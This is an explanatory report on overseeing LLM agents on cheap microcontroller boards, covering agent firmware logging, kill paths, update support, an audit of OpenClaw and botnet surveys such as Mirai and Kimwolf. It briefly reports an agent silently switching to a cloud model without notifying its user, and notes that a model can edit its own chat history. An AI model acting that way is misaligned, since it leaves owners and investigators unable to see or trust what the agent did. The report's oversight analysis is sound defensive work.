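# Oversight of AI agents embedded in cheap unmonitored hardware

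## What these agents are and what overseeing them requires

An AI agent on cheap hardware is a program on a small circuit board that sends readings from the board's sensors to a large language model, carries out the action the model returns, and repeats. Since early 2026, hobbyists and companies have released software that does this on boards costing a few dollars. Such a board can switch a heater, a pump or a door lock, and it can sit in a shed for years without anyone looking at it. Overseeing the agent requires that someone can find out what it did, someone can halt it, and someone is responsible for the result.

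### The parts

The computer on the cheapest boards is a microcontroller, a single chip that contains a processor, memory, and input and output ports (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021, *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things*). A popular model, the ESP32-S3, has 512 kilobytes of built-in working memory. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes has about thirty thousand times as much.

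Firmware is the software stored in a chip's permanent memory that makes the device work. On small devices, developers usually compile it into a single block, so fixing a fault tends to mean replacing the whole block. This can be done by cable or through the network, which is called an over-the-air update.

An IoT ("Internet of Things") device is an everyday object with a small computer and a network connection. *IoT Definitions* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, requires a device to have at least one sensor or actuator (a part that measures or acts on the physical world) and at least one network interface. The agency acknowledges in its slides that many other definitions exist, "so we picked one and moved on". Congress used the same definition in the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020.

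A language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and produces more text. It can't act on its own, so with a chatbot, the person reading the answer carries out any action. An agent adds software that acts on the model's output. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action the software can perform. The model outputs the name of a tool, the software performs the action and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the software reaches a stopping condition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, a model plus software that equips it with tools, and notes that people can deploy such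 systems with "little to no human oversight".

The last part is the access key, a long string of characters that a model's seller uses to identify which account to charge. DroneBot Workshop, an electronics tutorial site, shows how to put a key on a board running agent firmware called WireClaw. The owner opens an account with OpenRouter, a broker that sells access to many companies' models and asks for no credit card at sign-up. OpenRouter's site displays the key once. The owner enters the key and the Wi-Fi password on the board's setup page, and the board saves both in its permanent memory.

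### One cycle in a greenhouse

A hypothetical greenhouse owner buys a five-dollar board and wires it to a thermometer and to a relay (an electrical switch) that controls a heater. The owner loads some free agent software, pastes in an access key, types a single instruction to keep the seedlings above 8 degrees without wasting electricity, and then goes home.

At two in the morning the firmware reads the thermometer, which shows 4 degrees. It combines the owner's instruction, the last few readings and a list of available tools (read the thermometer, turn the heater on, turn it off) into a message. It attaches the access key and sends both over Wi-Fi to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The provider's server checks the key, runs the model, charges the account a fraction of a cent and sends back a short reply naming the tool that turns the heater on. The firmware matches the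 name to its own code and raises the voltage on one pin, which closes the relay and starts the heater. The firmware reports the outcome to the model, the model requests no further action, and the board waits ten minutes before the next cycle.

None of this is exotic. The DroneBot Workshop tutorial does much the same with a small lamp in place of the heater.

### Where the model runs

The greenhouse agent is a remote-model agent, meaning that its loop runs on the board and its model runs on the provider's server. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, calls this arrangement "hybrid". It suits cheap chips, and Espressif, which makes the ESP32, advertises it as a feature. The company's *ESP Large Language Model (LLM) Solution* offers language-model products "without running the LLM directly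 on the device".

The provider has the best outside view of a remote-model agent. Whoever runs an AI system can see its inputs and outputs by default, as Chan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Company policy determines how long the record lasts. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and it lets approved customers keep their content out of those logs. The provider also sees only the text. A message reporting 4 degrees could come from a greenhouse or a child's bedroom, and the server logs can't prove that a heater came on in response.

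The company that carries the owner's internet traffic sees less. It can see that the board keeps contacting a provider's address, and when, but encryption hides the content. Practitioners whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered these connections the most reliable sign of an agent available to outsiders today. But so much ordinary software now contacts the same addresses that volume alone is weak evidence, and only unusual scale or timing stands out. The provider, or a broker if one sits in between, can interrupt the agent by refusing the key. The internet company can block the connection, and the owner can unplug the board.

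Some firms also move the loop to the cloud and leave the device to receive commands. This gives them one central place to record what happens and enforce limits, as Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, but it requires sending all the operational data to outside servers.

The owner can also run a downloadable model on a computer at home and connect the board to it. Raspberry Pi, which makes small low-cost computers, describes the same agent software working with either a provider's key or a local model. With a local model, no provider receives the messages or bills the owner for them. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that no third party can see what the agent is doing. That is slightly too strong for WireClaw, because its owners mostly give it instructions through the chat service Telegram, which carries the conversation but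 not the sensor readings that stay on the board. Outsiders also have less power to interrupt the agent, since an internet company cannot block traffic that never leaves the house. The owner, however, can inspect both ends of the exchange between the board and the model.

An agent that runs on a local model may switch to a cloud model. Raspberry Pi suggests keeping a cloud model as a fallback, and in a test by Zhan and colleagues, an agent whose local model had failed switched to a cloud provider without notifying the user. Who can see the agent may therefore change from one cycle to the next.

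Finally, the model can run on the device itself, though microcontrollers can barely do this so far. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* describes a developer who released a language model for a ten-dollar ESP32-S3 board in July 2026. The model has 28.9 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To make it fit, the developer kept about 25 million of them in slow storage and had the board read only a few rows at a time. The model produces nearly ten tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. It writes short stories but cannot follow instructions, so it could not run the greenhouse. Larger boards can do more. Arduino's *How little does an AI agent need* (2026) advertises one that runs both agent and model without the cloud. On such a board, the only record is whatever the firmware keeps. Cutting the internet connection does not stop the agent, so somebody has to reach the board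 in person or over its own network.

For the cheapest hardware, the remote model is currently the most important case, and prices may keep it that way. One engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that memory had tripled in cost between 2024 and early 2026, which pushes capable models towards large providers. A smaller model that could follow simple instructions would change this, and would also change what the provider can observe.

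### Monitoring, stopping and accountability

According to the legal study *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), human oversight requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary. The greenhouse owner could have either ability without the other. Accountability is a separate matter, because keeping a log or being able to unplug the device does not determine who pays for dead seedlings.

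Monitoring means that someone can learn what the agent did. Chan and colleagues distinguish watching an agent as it acts, so that someone can step in, from keeping activity logs for later investigation. Nobody is watching the greenhouse at two in the morning. Afterward, the board's memory may contain a log entry, if the firmware writes one, and the provider's server probably has a copy of the exchange. A fire investigator would need the owner's help to get the log entry and the provider's help to get the copy, and would have to ask within the month.

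Stopping means that someone can halt the agent. The owner can cancel the access key remotely, but that only prevents new decisions. The pin keeps the voltage set by the last reply, so the heater stays on unless the firmware includes a safe default. Stopping is harder in designs such as WireClaw. As DroneBot Workshop explains, its model can turn a request into a stored rule, such as "heater on below 8 degrees", which the firmware then checks continuously without contacting any model. These rules survive a restart and would keep running even if the provider cut off the owner's account. *Regulating AI Agents* raises a more general doubt about emergency switches and about rollbacks, which are meant to reverse an agent's actions after the fact, because some actions cannot be undone. For example, turning the heater back on will not revive frozen seedlings.

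Accountability means that someone answers for what happened, and the agent cannot. According to a 1979 IBM training slide that Willison quotes, a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. That leaves the owner who typed the instruction, the volunteer who gave away the firmware, the factory that made the board and the provider that ran the model, and each can blame another. Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that tie an action to a particular agent and the people behind it, and suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents that lack one. This is sensible for bank transfers but does not help with the greenhouse, because a relay closes for any program that raises the voltage, and no company is there to refuse service.

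### What "unmonitored" means

People use the word loosely. It is more useful as a name for three absences that one can check for.

- No record that anyone can read without getting into the device itself.
- No working update path. The firmware must be able to fetch a new version and verify who issued it, and somebody must still be issuing new versions. Moran and colleagues add a component that reports which version each device runs; without it, nobody can tell which devices still carry a known fault.
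- No person watching, by which is meant someone who actually looks at the record and would notice a heater running in July.

A board can lack one of these and have the others. The greenhouse board leaves a record with its provider, but nobody reads it. If the board ran a local model, there would be no outside record either. The third absence is the hardest to fix, because constant attention defeats the purpose of buying the board, which for the greenhouse owner was to be able to sleep. *Regulating AI Agents* makes this point about agents in general: oversight costs money and reduces the autonomy that made the agent worth having.

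In industry, different people divide the work. Moran and colleagues distinguish the firmware's author, the device operator who manages a fleet day to day, the network operator and the user. In the greenhouse, a stranger on the internet wrote the firmware, and one hobbyist fills all the other roles.

### Why the price matters

Suppose a manufacturer makes a dollar of profit on each five-dollar board and sells 100,000 of them. That one-time profit of $100,000 might pay one engineer for a year, but the boards may run for ten. After that year, the manufacturer has a strong incentive to declare end of support, the date after which it issues no more security updates, and move on to the next product. Moran and colleagues list this among the problems that technical standards alone do not solve. They say device operators need some incentive to use updates and to demand them from vendors, and critical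 repairs have to remain available after a product is discontinued or its vendor closes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns buyers of AI-enabled devices that a device without updates becomes easier to break into over time.

The owner also has little financial reason to check the board, because an hour spent checking it costs more than the board itself. For devices in remote places, Moran and colleagues call manual repair "cost prohibitive".

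Low prices also spread the devices among many owners. A regulator can telephone a company that has 100,000 boards in its factories, but if the boards are in 100,000 greenhouses, there is probably no list of the owners, and many owners will have forgotten the board. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises households to keep a list of their own smart devices, which suggests that few do. Arduino presents low cost per unit as a reason to put agents in many more places. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the boards, but people will surely deploy more agents as each one gets cheaper.

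The model provider is the exception because it earns a little from every cycle for as long as the board runs, and it can use that income to pay for logs and staff. A board with a local model generates no income for anyone after the sale.

### The evidence

Public evidence on who can see, stop and answer for such agents comes from the code and manuals of published agent software, surveys of deployed devices, attempts to stop botnets (hijacked devices run by one controller), cases in which companies cut devices off or lost control of them, controlled experiments, engineering designs, and law. Most of it concerns older devices, such as cameras and routers, that never ran an agent. Research on the agents themselves is thin where it would help most. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (2026), a literature survey, found only three studies on how agents preserve their state, communicate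 and move between machines, although mobile and industrial devices depend on these abilities. The older cases are a fair guide to the problems of cheap hardware and absent owners, which the greenhouse board shares with any neglected camera. They are much less useful for understanding what happens when a language model chooses the next action, because a camera's firmware repeats a fixed routine.

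## What published agent software records and allows

The software these agents run is the closest thing to direct evidence about them, and anyone can download and read most of it. Source code can settle a question without a test. For example, if the firmware has no instruction to save an action, no board running it will have a record of that action. Documentation is weaker evidence because it describes what a developer meant to build. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a comparison of agent designs, notes that evidence on the smallest agents comes mainly from code repositories and official documentation.

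### From OpenClaw to a five-dollar chip

Most of this software descends from or imitates OpenClaw, a free program that runs on an ordinary computer and gives a language model access to a person's files, chat accounts and command line. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) dates it to 24 November 2025 and calls it the first agent of its kind. According to *ClawMobile* (2026), the owner can set permissions at several levels, from the whole installation down to a single session. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that OpenClaw stores the state of each session, the results of its actions and running logs, partly so that someone can later trace what happened.

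Other programmers soon made smaller versions. Nanobot, written in Python, appeared on 1 February 2026 with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. PicoClaw, which followed within two weeks, needs only 10 megabytes of spare memory and runs on Linux boards that cost about ten dollars. On 13 February, CNX Software, a news site about small computers, reported on MimiClaw, which runs on an ESP32-S3 microcontroller without Linux. The move from a desktop program to a microcontroller took 81 days. The site explained that chat apps and online models do most of the processing, leaving little for the board.

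The title of MimiClaw's README (the introductory page of a code repository) advertises an assistant on a $5 chip, and the parts list prices a suitable board at about $10. The board needs 16 megabytes of permanent storage and 8 megabytes of additional working memory. It draws half a watt, which costs roughly a dollar a year, too little for anyone to notice a forgotten board from the electricity bill.

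Several other projects run on the same family of chips. PycoClaw, which CNX Software covered on 18 March 2026, has about 2 megabytes of firmware and more features than MimiClaw. The developer of zclaw aims to keep all its firmware, including networking and encryption, within 888 kibibytes (a little under a megabyte). WireClaw, the rule-storing firmware from the DroneBot Workshop tutorial, needs 4 megabytes of storage. Espressif, which makes the chips, has released its own version, ESP-Claw.

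In ZeroClaw, the agent runs on a larger computer and sends short commands to the ESP32 through a cable. According to ZeroClaw's *ESP32 GPIO Reference*, a command specifies a pin and a value, and the board sends back a confirmation when it is done. This setup is easier to oversee than an agent on the chip because the larger computer has room for a proper log.

### One message through MimiClaw

Suppose the greenhouse owner installs MimiClaw and sends a Telegram message from home asking whether the seedlings are warm enough. MimicLaw, an independent guide to the source code of MimiClaw version 0.1.0, lets a reader follow the message through the code.

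1. The board repeatedly asks Telegram's server for new messages over Wi-Fi. Since the board opens the connection, this works without exposing the board to the internet.
2. One of the chip's two processor cores handles the network. It passes the message to the other core, which runs the agent loop.
3. The loop loads the last 20 messages of the conversation and assembles a long instruction from text files on the board. SOUL.md describes the assistant's personality, USER.md describes the owner, and MEMORY.md contains whatever the assistant should always remember. The loop adds the last three days' notes and a list of tools.
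4. The board sends all this to the model provider and waits for the reply.
5. If the model requests a tool, the firmware runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It makes at most ten such calls for each message.
6. The board saves the owner's message and the model's final answer, and sends the answer to Telegram.

It is unclear whether any of this software can switch on a heater. In February, CNX Software reported that owners could read temperatures and flip switches by chat, and a comparison it published in March credits MimiClaw with basic pin control. But the README, in a copy kept by the electronics company DFRobot, lists only five tools, which search the web, fetch the time, and add, list and remove scheduled jobs. MimicLaw lists six for version 0.1.0, covering search, time and files. Neither list includes a tool for setting a pin. The lists are better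 evidence than the news articles because the model can only request tools that the firmware offers. Another version may include a pin tool. Otherwise, the greenhouse owner would have to write one and recompile the firmware.

With that tool added, the model could have the firmware switch on the heater. The board would then save the owner's question and an answer such as "The heater is now on", but not the tool call in between. According to MimicLaw, the firmware discards tool calls to keep the history files small. The history file therefore shows what the model told the owner, but not what the firmware did. If the model had also switched on the pump without mentioning it, the file would be the same. The provider receives a fuller record, because each new request within the loop includes the earlier tool calls and their results.

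Even the saved conversation is weak evidence. In version 0.1.0, the model can write and edit files in the storage area that also holds the chat history, and MimicLaw mentions no protected folder. An owner with a cable can erase a conversation with one command. These features are sensible for a personal assistant, but a fire investigator could not rely on a record that is so easy to change.

MimiClaw also acts when nobody has sent a message. According to its README, the model can schedule its own jobs, including repeating ones, and these survive a restart. The board also checks a task list every 30 minutes and sends any unfinished item to the model. At up to ten model calls per check, the 48 daily checks alone could produce 480 calls. The ten-call limit applies to each message, so it does not cap the daily total.

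### The projects compared

The table below compares OpenClaw with six projects for microcontrollers. The entries for PycoClaw come from CNX Software, those for WireClaw from DroneBot Workshop, and those for ESP-Claw from Claw Times, a news site that covers agent software. The zclaw entries come from the project's README and a copy of its manual. "Not documented" means that these descriptions don't mention a feature, though the software may still have it.

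| Software | Where the model runs | What it logs, and where | Over-the-air updates | Who may command it | Limits fixed in the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Provider's server or owner's computer | Session state, action results and running logs, on the host computer | Does not apply (ordinary software releases) | People on connected chat services | Not documented; the owner sets permissions |
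| MimiClaw | Provider's server | Chat messages without tool steps, on the board | Yes | Telegram users; programs on the home network; anyone with a cable | Ten model calls per message |
| PycoClaw | Provider's server or owner's computer | Memory on the board; action log not documented | Yes | Users of Telegram or the developer's own app | Not documented |
| zclaw | Provider's server or owner's computer | Memory on the board; action log not documented | Not documented | Telegram chats on an approved list | Not documented |
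| WireClaw | Provider's server or owner's computer | Memory and current rules, on the board; action log not documented | Not documented | Telegram users; other devices on its messaging network; anyone with a cable or access to its web page | Stored rules can use only six types of action |
| ESP-Claw | Provider's server or owner's computer | Memory on the board; action log not documented | Not documented | Telegram users; other agents | Not documented |
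| Animus | Wherever the outside agent's model runs | Every switching, refusal and automatic switch-off; location not documented | Not documented | Programs on the home network, with a password-like token if the owner sets one | Permitted pins; automatic switch-off; safe state at start-up |

The logging column is the most worrying, because only one of the six microcontroller projects, Animus, documents a log of actions. Most of the others have a memory file, which is easy to mistake for a log but contains only what the model has judged useful for later, such as the owner's favourite colour in the WireClaw tutorial. A log would record what happened whether or not the model considered it worth remembering.

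MimiClaw's update method looks sound. Its storage has two slots for firmware, so the board can write a new version beside the old one and then switch to it. But neither the README nor MimicLaw describes who publishes new versions, or whether a board ever looks for one without being told. PycoClaw also advertises updates. Its developer calls the platform open source, but the CNX Software reviewer could not find the firmware's source code. Without it, an outsider can't check what an update changes or what the firmware logs. Published designs for secure updates address only part of this problem, by using signatures to prove who issued a file.

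A firmware version is also less informative about these boards than it would be about a camera. ESP-Claw stores new behaviours as "skills", which pair written instructions with short scripts. Claw Times reports that owners can create and activate skills by chat, without recompiling. PycoClaw's code can change while the board is running, and WireClaw's rules accumulate through conversation. Two boards with identical firmware may therefore behave quite differently, but the reporting component that Moran and colleagues propose, which sends each device's version to the fleet's manager, would list them as the same.

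WireClaw shows its current rules on a web page but not past ones, and a rule can disable or delete other rules. DroneBot Workshop's tutorial explains that a rule fires once when its condition becomes true and resets when the condition clears, but it does not describe the reset as undoing the action. A greenhouse owner who asks for the heater to come on below 8 degrees should probably ask for a second rule that turns it off.

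The projects also differ in how well they identify whoever gave a command. zclaw keeps a list of approved Telegram chats. WireClaw's setup page asks for the owner's chat number. MimiClaw's documented settings include no list of approved senders, and the board also accepts connections from programs on the home network. Its history files give some record of where commands came from, because each file's name includes the Telegram chat number. For a program on the home network, the name includes only a connection number, which would not help identify the person or computer responsible.

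### Limits that the model cannot change

Animus is firmware that lets an agent on another computer use the board's pins as tools, whereas the other projects are themselves agents. The agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. The developer objects that earlier projects give a model unrestricted access to the pins, so it could damage the board by using a pin number that doesn't exist, or leave a pump running all night.

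In Animus, every command to a pin passes through one piece of code, and the owner sets that code's limits before compiling the firmware. The owner lists the permitted pins, and the firmware rejects commands to any others. Each output also has a maximum running time, after which a hardware timer switches it off, even if the Wi-Fi has failed or the agent has crashed. The README gives the example of a water pump that stops after five seconds. A model cannot change these limits over the network.

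This would solve one of the greenhouse's problems, which is that cancelling the access key stops new decisions but leaves the heater on. Suppose the owner gives the heater a limit of 15 minutes and the agent repeats its "on" command every ten minutes. If each command restarts the timer, the heater runs for as long as the agent keeps working and switches off within 15 minutes of the agent stopping. The seedlings might still freeze, but the shed is much less likely to burn down.

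The protection has gaps. The README describes no limit on how soon an agent may switch an output on again, so a pump with a five-second limit could still run for most of the night in five-second bursts. The limits also depend on the owner choosing safe values. Animus logs refusals, which would be useful evidence of an agent misbehaving, but the README does not describe where the log is kept or for how long. If the board only prints the log over a cable, no record would remain unless a computer was connected at the time.

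Animus has these limits and runs on the same five-dollar chips as the other projects, so the other projects lack such limits mostly because their developers chose not to include them.

### How long a log would last

The chip's small storage is a better reason for keeping poor records, but not a very good one. Suppose a board logs every step in full, including the time, the model's text, the tool and the result, at 2 kilobytes per step. An agent that takes 50 steps a day would write 100 kilobytes a day and fill 4 megabytes of storage in 40 days.

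After that, the firmware must either overwrite the oldest records or stop logging. Overwriting is usually better, but it destroys the evidence of a fault that began in March and caused damage in May. If logging stops, the board keeps a complete record of its first 40 days but records nothing about a later fire.

How long the log lasts depends heavily on the file space and the number of calls a day. MimiClaw reserves 12 of its 16 megabytes for files, so the same log would last 120 days. The log would last less than two weeks at 480 calls a day, which MimiClaw's task list could produce.

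Shorter entries make a much bigger difference. The time, tool name, setting and result can fit in about 100 bytes. At 50 steps a day, that is 5 kilobytes a day, so 4 megabytes would last 800 days. A cheap board therefore has room to record over two years of its agent's actions, or about six weeks if the model's explanations are included. Two years of bare actions would be far more useful than MimiClaw's saved conversations for working out why a heater was on.

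However compact it is, a log kept only on the board may burn with the shed.

### What fits on the chip

Storage also limits which models a board can run by itself. Killian (2026), in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*, reports that the developer of the July 2026 story-writing model made it fit by using per-layer embeddings, a Google technique, to put a large table of its parameters in the board's 16 megabytes of permanent storage.

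A capable agent needs a far larger model. Claw Times describes a test of ESP-Claw in which Adam Conway of the technology site XDA Developers connected a board to Qwen 3.6, a model running on a computer in the same network. Qwen 3.6 had 27 billion parameters, over 900 times as many as the model on the chip. It ran on a powerful graphics card and took seconds to respond.

Speed would also be a problem. MimiClaw sets aside about 16 kilobytes for its standing instruction, or roughly 4,000 tokens of English. If the small model read text as fast as it writes, at 9.88 tokens a second, it would take nearly seven minutes to read the instruction before it could begin to answer. That would just about fit a ten-minute cycle in the greenhouse, but the model would not understand the instruction.

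The model would also take up storage that the log needs. The roughly 25 million parameters in permanent storage, compressed to a common four bits each, take up 12.5 megabytes, slightly more than MimiClaw reserves for all its files. An agent that ran entirely on such a chip would have little space for the only record of its actions. Larger storage chips would ease this, but for now the cheapest boards need a model that runs elsewhere, where someone else could keep a record.

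### The OpenClaw audit

Reading code can also reveal mistakes that its developers missed. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in widely used free software. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the OpenClaw developers' published account, the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which two were of high severity, 16 medium and six low. None was critical. The developers fixed all those that needed action.

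The most important lesson for oversight, which ClawBeat attributes to the audit, is that software must check permissions while a task is running, so that a withdrawal takes effect immediately. Suppose the greenhouse owner tells an agent in the morning to keep the temperature at 20 degrees until evening, then at noon withdraws its permission to use the heater. If the software checks permission only when the task begins, the agent will keep using the heater all afternoon. The owner's settings page would show that the agent has no access, which is worse than having no settings page.

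Two other recurring faults in OpenClaw would matter on a microcontroller. It sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, and it sometimes checked one resource and then acted on a different one. The DroneBot Workshop tutorial has a harmless example of the first fault in WireClaw, where the owner can switch the same lamp by its name or by its pin number. A ban on one would be useless if it did not cover the other. Animus reduces both risks by putting its checks in the only code that can reach a pin.

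Fixes to OpenClaw do not automatically carry over to smaller projects such as MimiClaw, which reimplements OpenClaw's design in C. Some of the audited faults could not occur in the smaller projects because they lack the relevant features. For example, MimiClaw's documentation describes no permissions that an owner could withdraw from a running task, though the owner can remove a scheduled job, cancel the access key or unplug the device.

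Agent projects for cheap chips also have fewer people to find and fix mistakes. OpenClaw has a non-profit foundation with a full-time team, and it still struggled with the number of security reports it received. At one point it had 109 reports marked critical, of which its maintainers had closed 95 as invalid, according to its blog. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to avoid adding to this burden by having security engineers review findings before passing them to a project. In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). A hobbyist who maintains chip firmware in the evenings could not deal with anything like that volume. The published descriptions of MimiClaw, WireClaw and Animus mention no outside audit.

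### What code cannot show

Published software shows what a board could do, but not how many boards are doing it. The nearest available numbers are stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* counted about 366,000 for OpenClaw and 41,000 for Nanobot. Stars measure interest among programmers and are not even a rough count of devices, because people can star a project they never install, and a company can put it on 10,000 boards without adding a star.

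Code also doesn't show how owners configure their boards. In Animus, the token that restricts access is optional, and the repository has no record of how many owners set one. Owners choose which model to use, edit the personality file, approve chats and decide what to wire to the pins. The same zclaw firmware could control a reading lamp or a gas valve. Owners can also alter the code before installing it, and may have to if they want MimiClaw to switch a heater. Once other people begin to copy free software, it has no single official version. DFRobot, for example, has its own copy of MimiClaw.

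Model providers could answer part of the first question. According to MimicLaw, each request from MimiClaw begins with a statement that the model is an assistant running on an ESP32-S3. WireClaw's standard instruction is similar, although the owner can edit it from a web page. A provider could search its recent requests for these sentences to make a reasonable minimum estimate of how many accounts run such agents. The estimate would exclude every board that uses a local model.

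## What surveys of deployed devices show

Researchers have counted neglected devices for years without help from their owners or sellers, though none of these researchers were trying to count AI agents. Most of the work concerns botnets, because a hijacked device sends out traffic that outsiders can record. A smaller part covers manufacturers' promises of support and old software that is still reachable over the internet.

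### The Mirai botnet

In autumn 2016, a botnet called Mirai knocked several large websites offline by flooding them, or companies they relied on, with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They relied mainly on a network telescope, which records all traffic sent to a block of 4.7 million internet addresses. Mirai's devices contacted addresses at random, so some of their messages reached the telescope, and a quirk in Mirai's code marked each one. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion messages with that mark, when chance alone should have produced about 86.

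These messages came from 55.4 million addresses, but a single camera could have used many of them over the seven months, because internet companies usually change a household's address from time to time. Antonakakis and colleagues therefore counted only the devices active at the start of each hour. On that measure, Mirai reached nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016. It peaked at the end of November at 600,000 devices, about 1% of the number of addresses, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

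Data from the victims supports the method. A company that defended the journalist Brian Krebs's website supplied 12,847 addresses from one attack, and 96.4% of them matched Mirai addresses that the telescope had recorded. Only 71% matched for a later attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, so other devices may have taken part.

Identifying the devices was harder. The team compared the addresses with the results of routine internet scans, but could determine a type or maker for only 31.5% of the responses. Most of those were security cameras, video recorders and home routers, and a few large manufacturers made many of them.

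Default passwords explain much of the Mirai botnet's size. Its published code contained 62 pairs of usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings for particular products. These were enough to hijack hundreds of thousands of devices, because a manufacturer that sets one default password for a product puts the same weakness in every unit it sells.

Mirai did not survive a restart, so owners could have cleared the infection by briefly unplugging the device. But the device would still have had the same password and could soon have been infected again. Few owners had any reason to try, since a camera that still shows a picture raises little suspicion. Most infected devices also used little data to search for others, at an estimated rate below 250 bytes a second, while a video call uses hundreds of times as much. The estimate is somewhat low because it ignores the devices' other activity.

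The November peak came after a new version of Mirai affected home routers, including those of the German company Deutsche Telekom. The company could update its customers' routers automatically, and Antonakakis and colleagues think its patch best explains the fall that followed. Most of the affected cameras and recorders had no comparable update system.

Much of the remaining decline occurred in a few companies' networks. The number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 38,589, or 98.5%, between September 2016 and February 2017. The count fell by 90.2% at VNPT in Vietnam and by 80.2% at Claro. The researchers suspect that the network companies acted. This is plausible, because it is unlikely that nearly all of one company's customers fixed their cameras in the same five months while other companies' customers did not.

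The researchers had no easy way to tell the owners, because nothing public identifies who owns a camera on the internet, and its maker often cannot reach the buyer. The researchers suggest that devices could at least register an email address with the manufacturer.

### How long makers promise support

A buyer who wants a device that can be updated needs to know how long the updates will last. In September and October 2024, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, tried to find this out for 184 smart products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to blood pressure monitors. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the product pages (88.6%) gave neither a support period nor an end date.

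The staff then searched Google and did not find the information for 124 products. For about 120 of the 184, neither search found it. For another 30, the manufacturer had published it elsewhere on its website but not on the product page.

Some of the answers were unreliable. Two product pages advertised "lifetime" support, but the makers' support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. Google's AI summary gave a third product's battery life, three to six months, as the length of time the product would receive updates.

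The study measures how hard it is to find a promise of updates, not how often makers stop issuing them. A maker that promises nothing may still issue updates for ten years. The FTC staff allowed three minutes for each search and did not open manuals or warranties, so they will have missed some promises. But the sample came largely from products that reviewers had tested or recommended, and the cheapest unbranded devices are probably worse. A Consumer Reports study that the staff cite found that only three of 21 major appliance brands told consumers how long they guaranteed updates.

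The same problem is harder for the greenhouse owner. The company that sold the board may support the chip for years, but that does not oblige the volunteer who wrote the agent firmware to maintain it.

### Old software still in use

Internet scans can find software still in use after support ends. A scanner contacts many addresses, records which ones respond, and reads how their software identifies itself. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that in July 2026 over 500,000 hosts (addresses where a machine responds) were still running Boa, a small web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. More than 82,000 of these hosts appeared to be Wi-Fi cameras.

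Some of these devices are fairly new. Chip makers supply a kit of ready-made software with their chips, and device makers build on top of it, sometimes without knowing what it contains. A camera made long after 2005 may include Boa because somebody put it in the kit years earlier. The device maker may then issue updates that fix its own code but leave Boa unchanged.

Owners usually can't replace a faulty part of a device's firmware themselves. Censys explains that consumer firmware tends to carry the manufacturer's signature, so only a new release from the manufacturer can fix the fault. A discontinued product will get no new release, and the signature, which protects updates from tampering, also stops a capable owner from repairing the device. Owners of boards running MimiClaw, however, can change the published code and install it by cable, if they have the skill and still remember the board.

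The count of half a million devices running Boa gives a fair idea of how long old software survives, but not of how many devices are in danger. Some makers may have repaired their own copies of Boa, and a scan that reads the server's name can't detect those repairs. The count has also been falling gradually for several years. But the scan misses every device that a home router shields from incoming connections, which probably includes most devices in most homes.

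Censys also found 117,000 login pages for home fibre routers open to the internet, and took this as a sign that many users keep the factory settings. That inference is weaker, because the owner may have changed the password without closing the page, and the internet provider that supplied the router may have left the page open.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Botnets have grown a good deal since 2016. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai that researchers first identified in 2024, consists of routers, video recorders and similar devices. Kimwolf, which appeared in 2025, consists mainly of Android TV boxes, small computers that play internet video on a television. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security laboratory XLab, attributes both botnets to the same group.

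Devices in the Kimwolf botnet look up a domain name to find the servers that control them. At the start of December 2025, XLab took over one of the botnet's domain names, and the devices that used it began to contact XLab instead. XLab counted about 1.36 million IP addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. It saw 2.7 million different addresses over the three days, and its running total later passed 3.66 million.

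From this, XLab estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. The figure is close to the count on the busiest day, when other organisations had shut down some of Kimwolf's remaining servers and more devices than usual fell back on the name that XLab held. XLab considers the estimate conservative because it controlled only some of the names and because people in different time zones switch off their TV boxes at different hours. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* reports a similar estimate, over 2 million, from the security firm Synthient.

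The traffic was conspicuous. In the autumn, one of Kimwolf's domain names overtook Google's at the top of the internet company Cloudflare's public ranking of the most popular domains. More than a million boxes were looking up a name that people had no reason to type. Security researchers, rather than the boxes' owners, raised the alarm.

Mirai's other descendants are still active. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of Mirai-type attack traffic, about a fifth of the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

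### Why the counts differ

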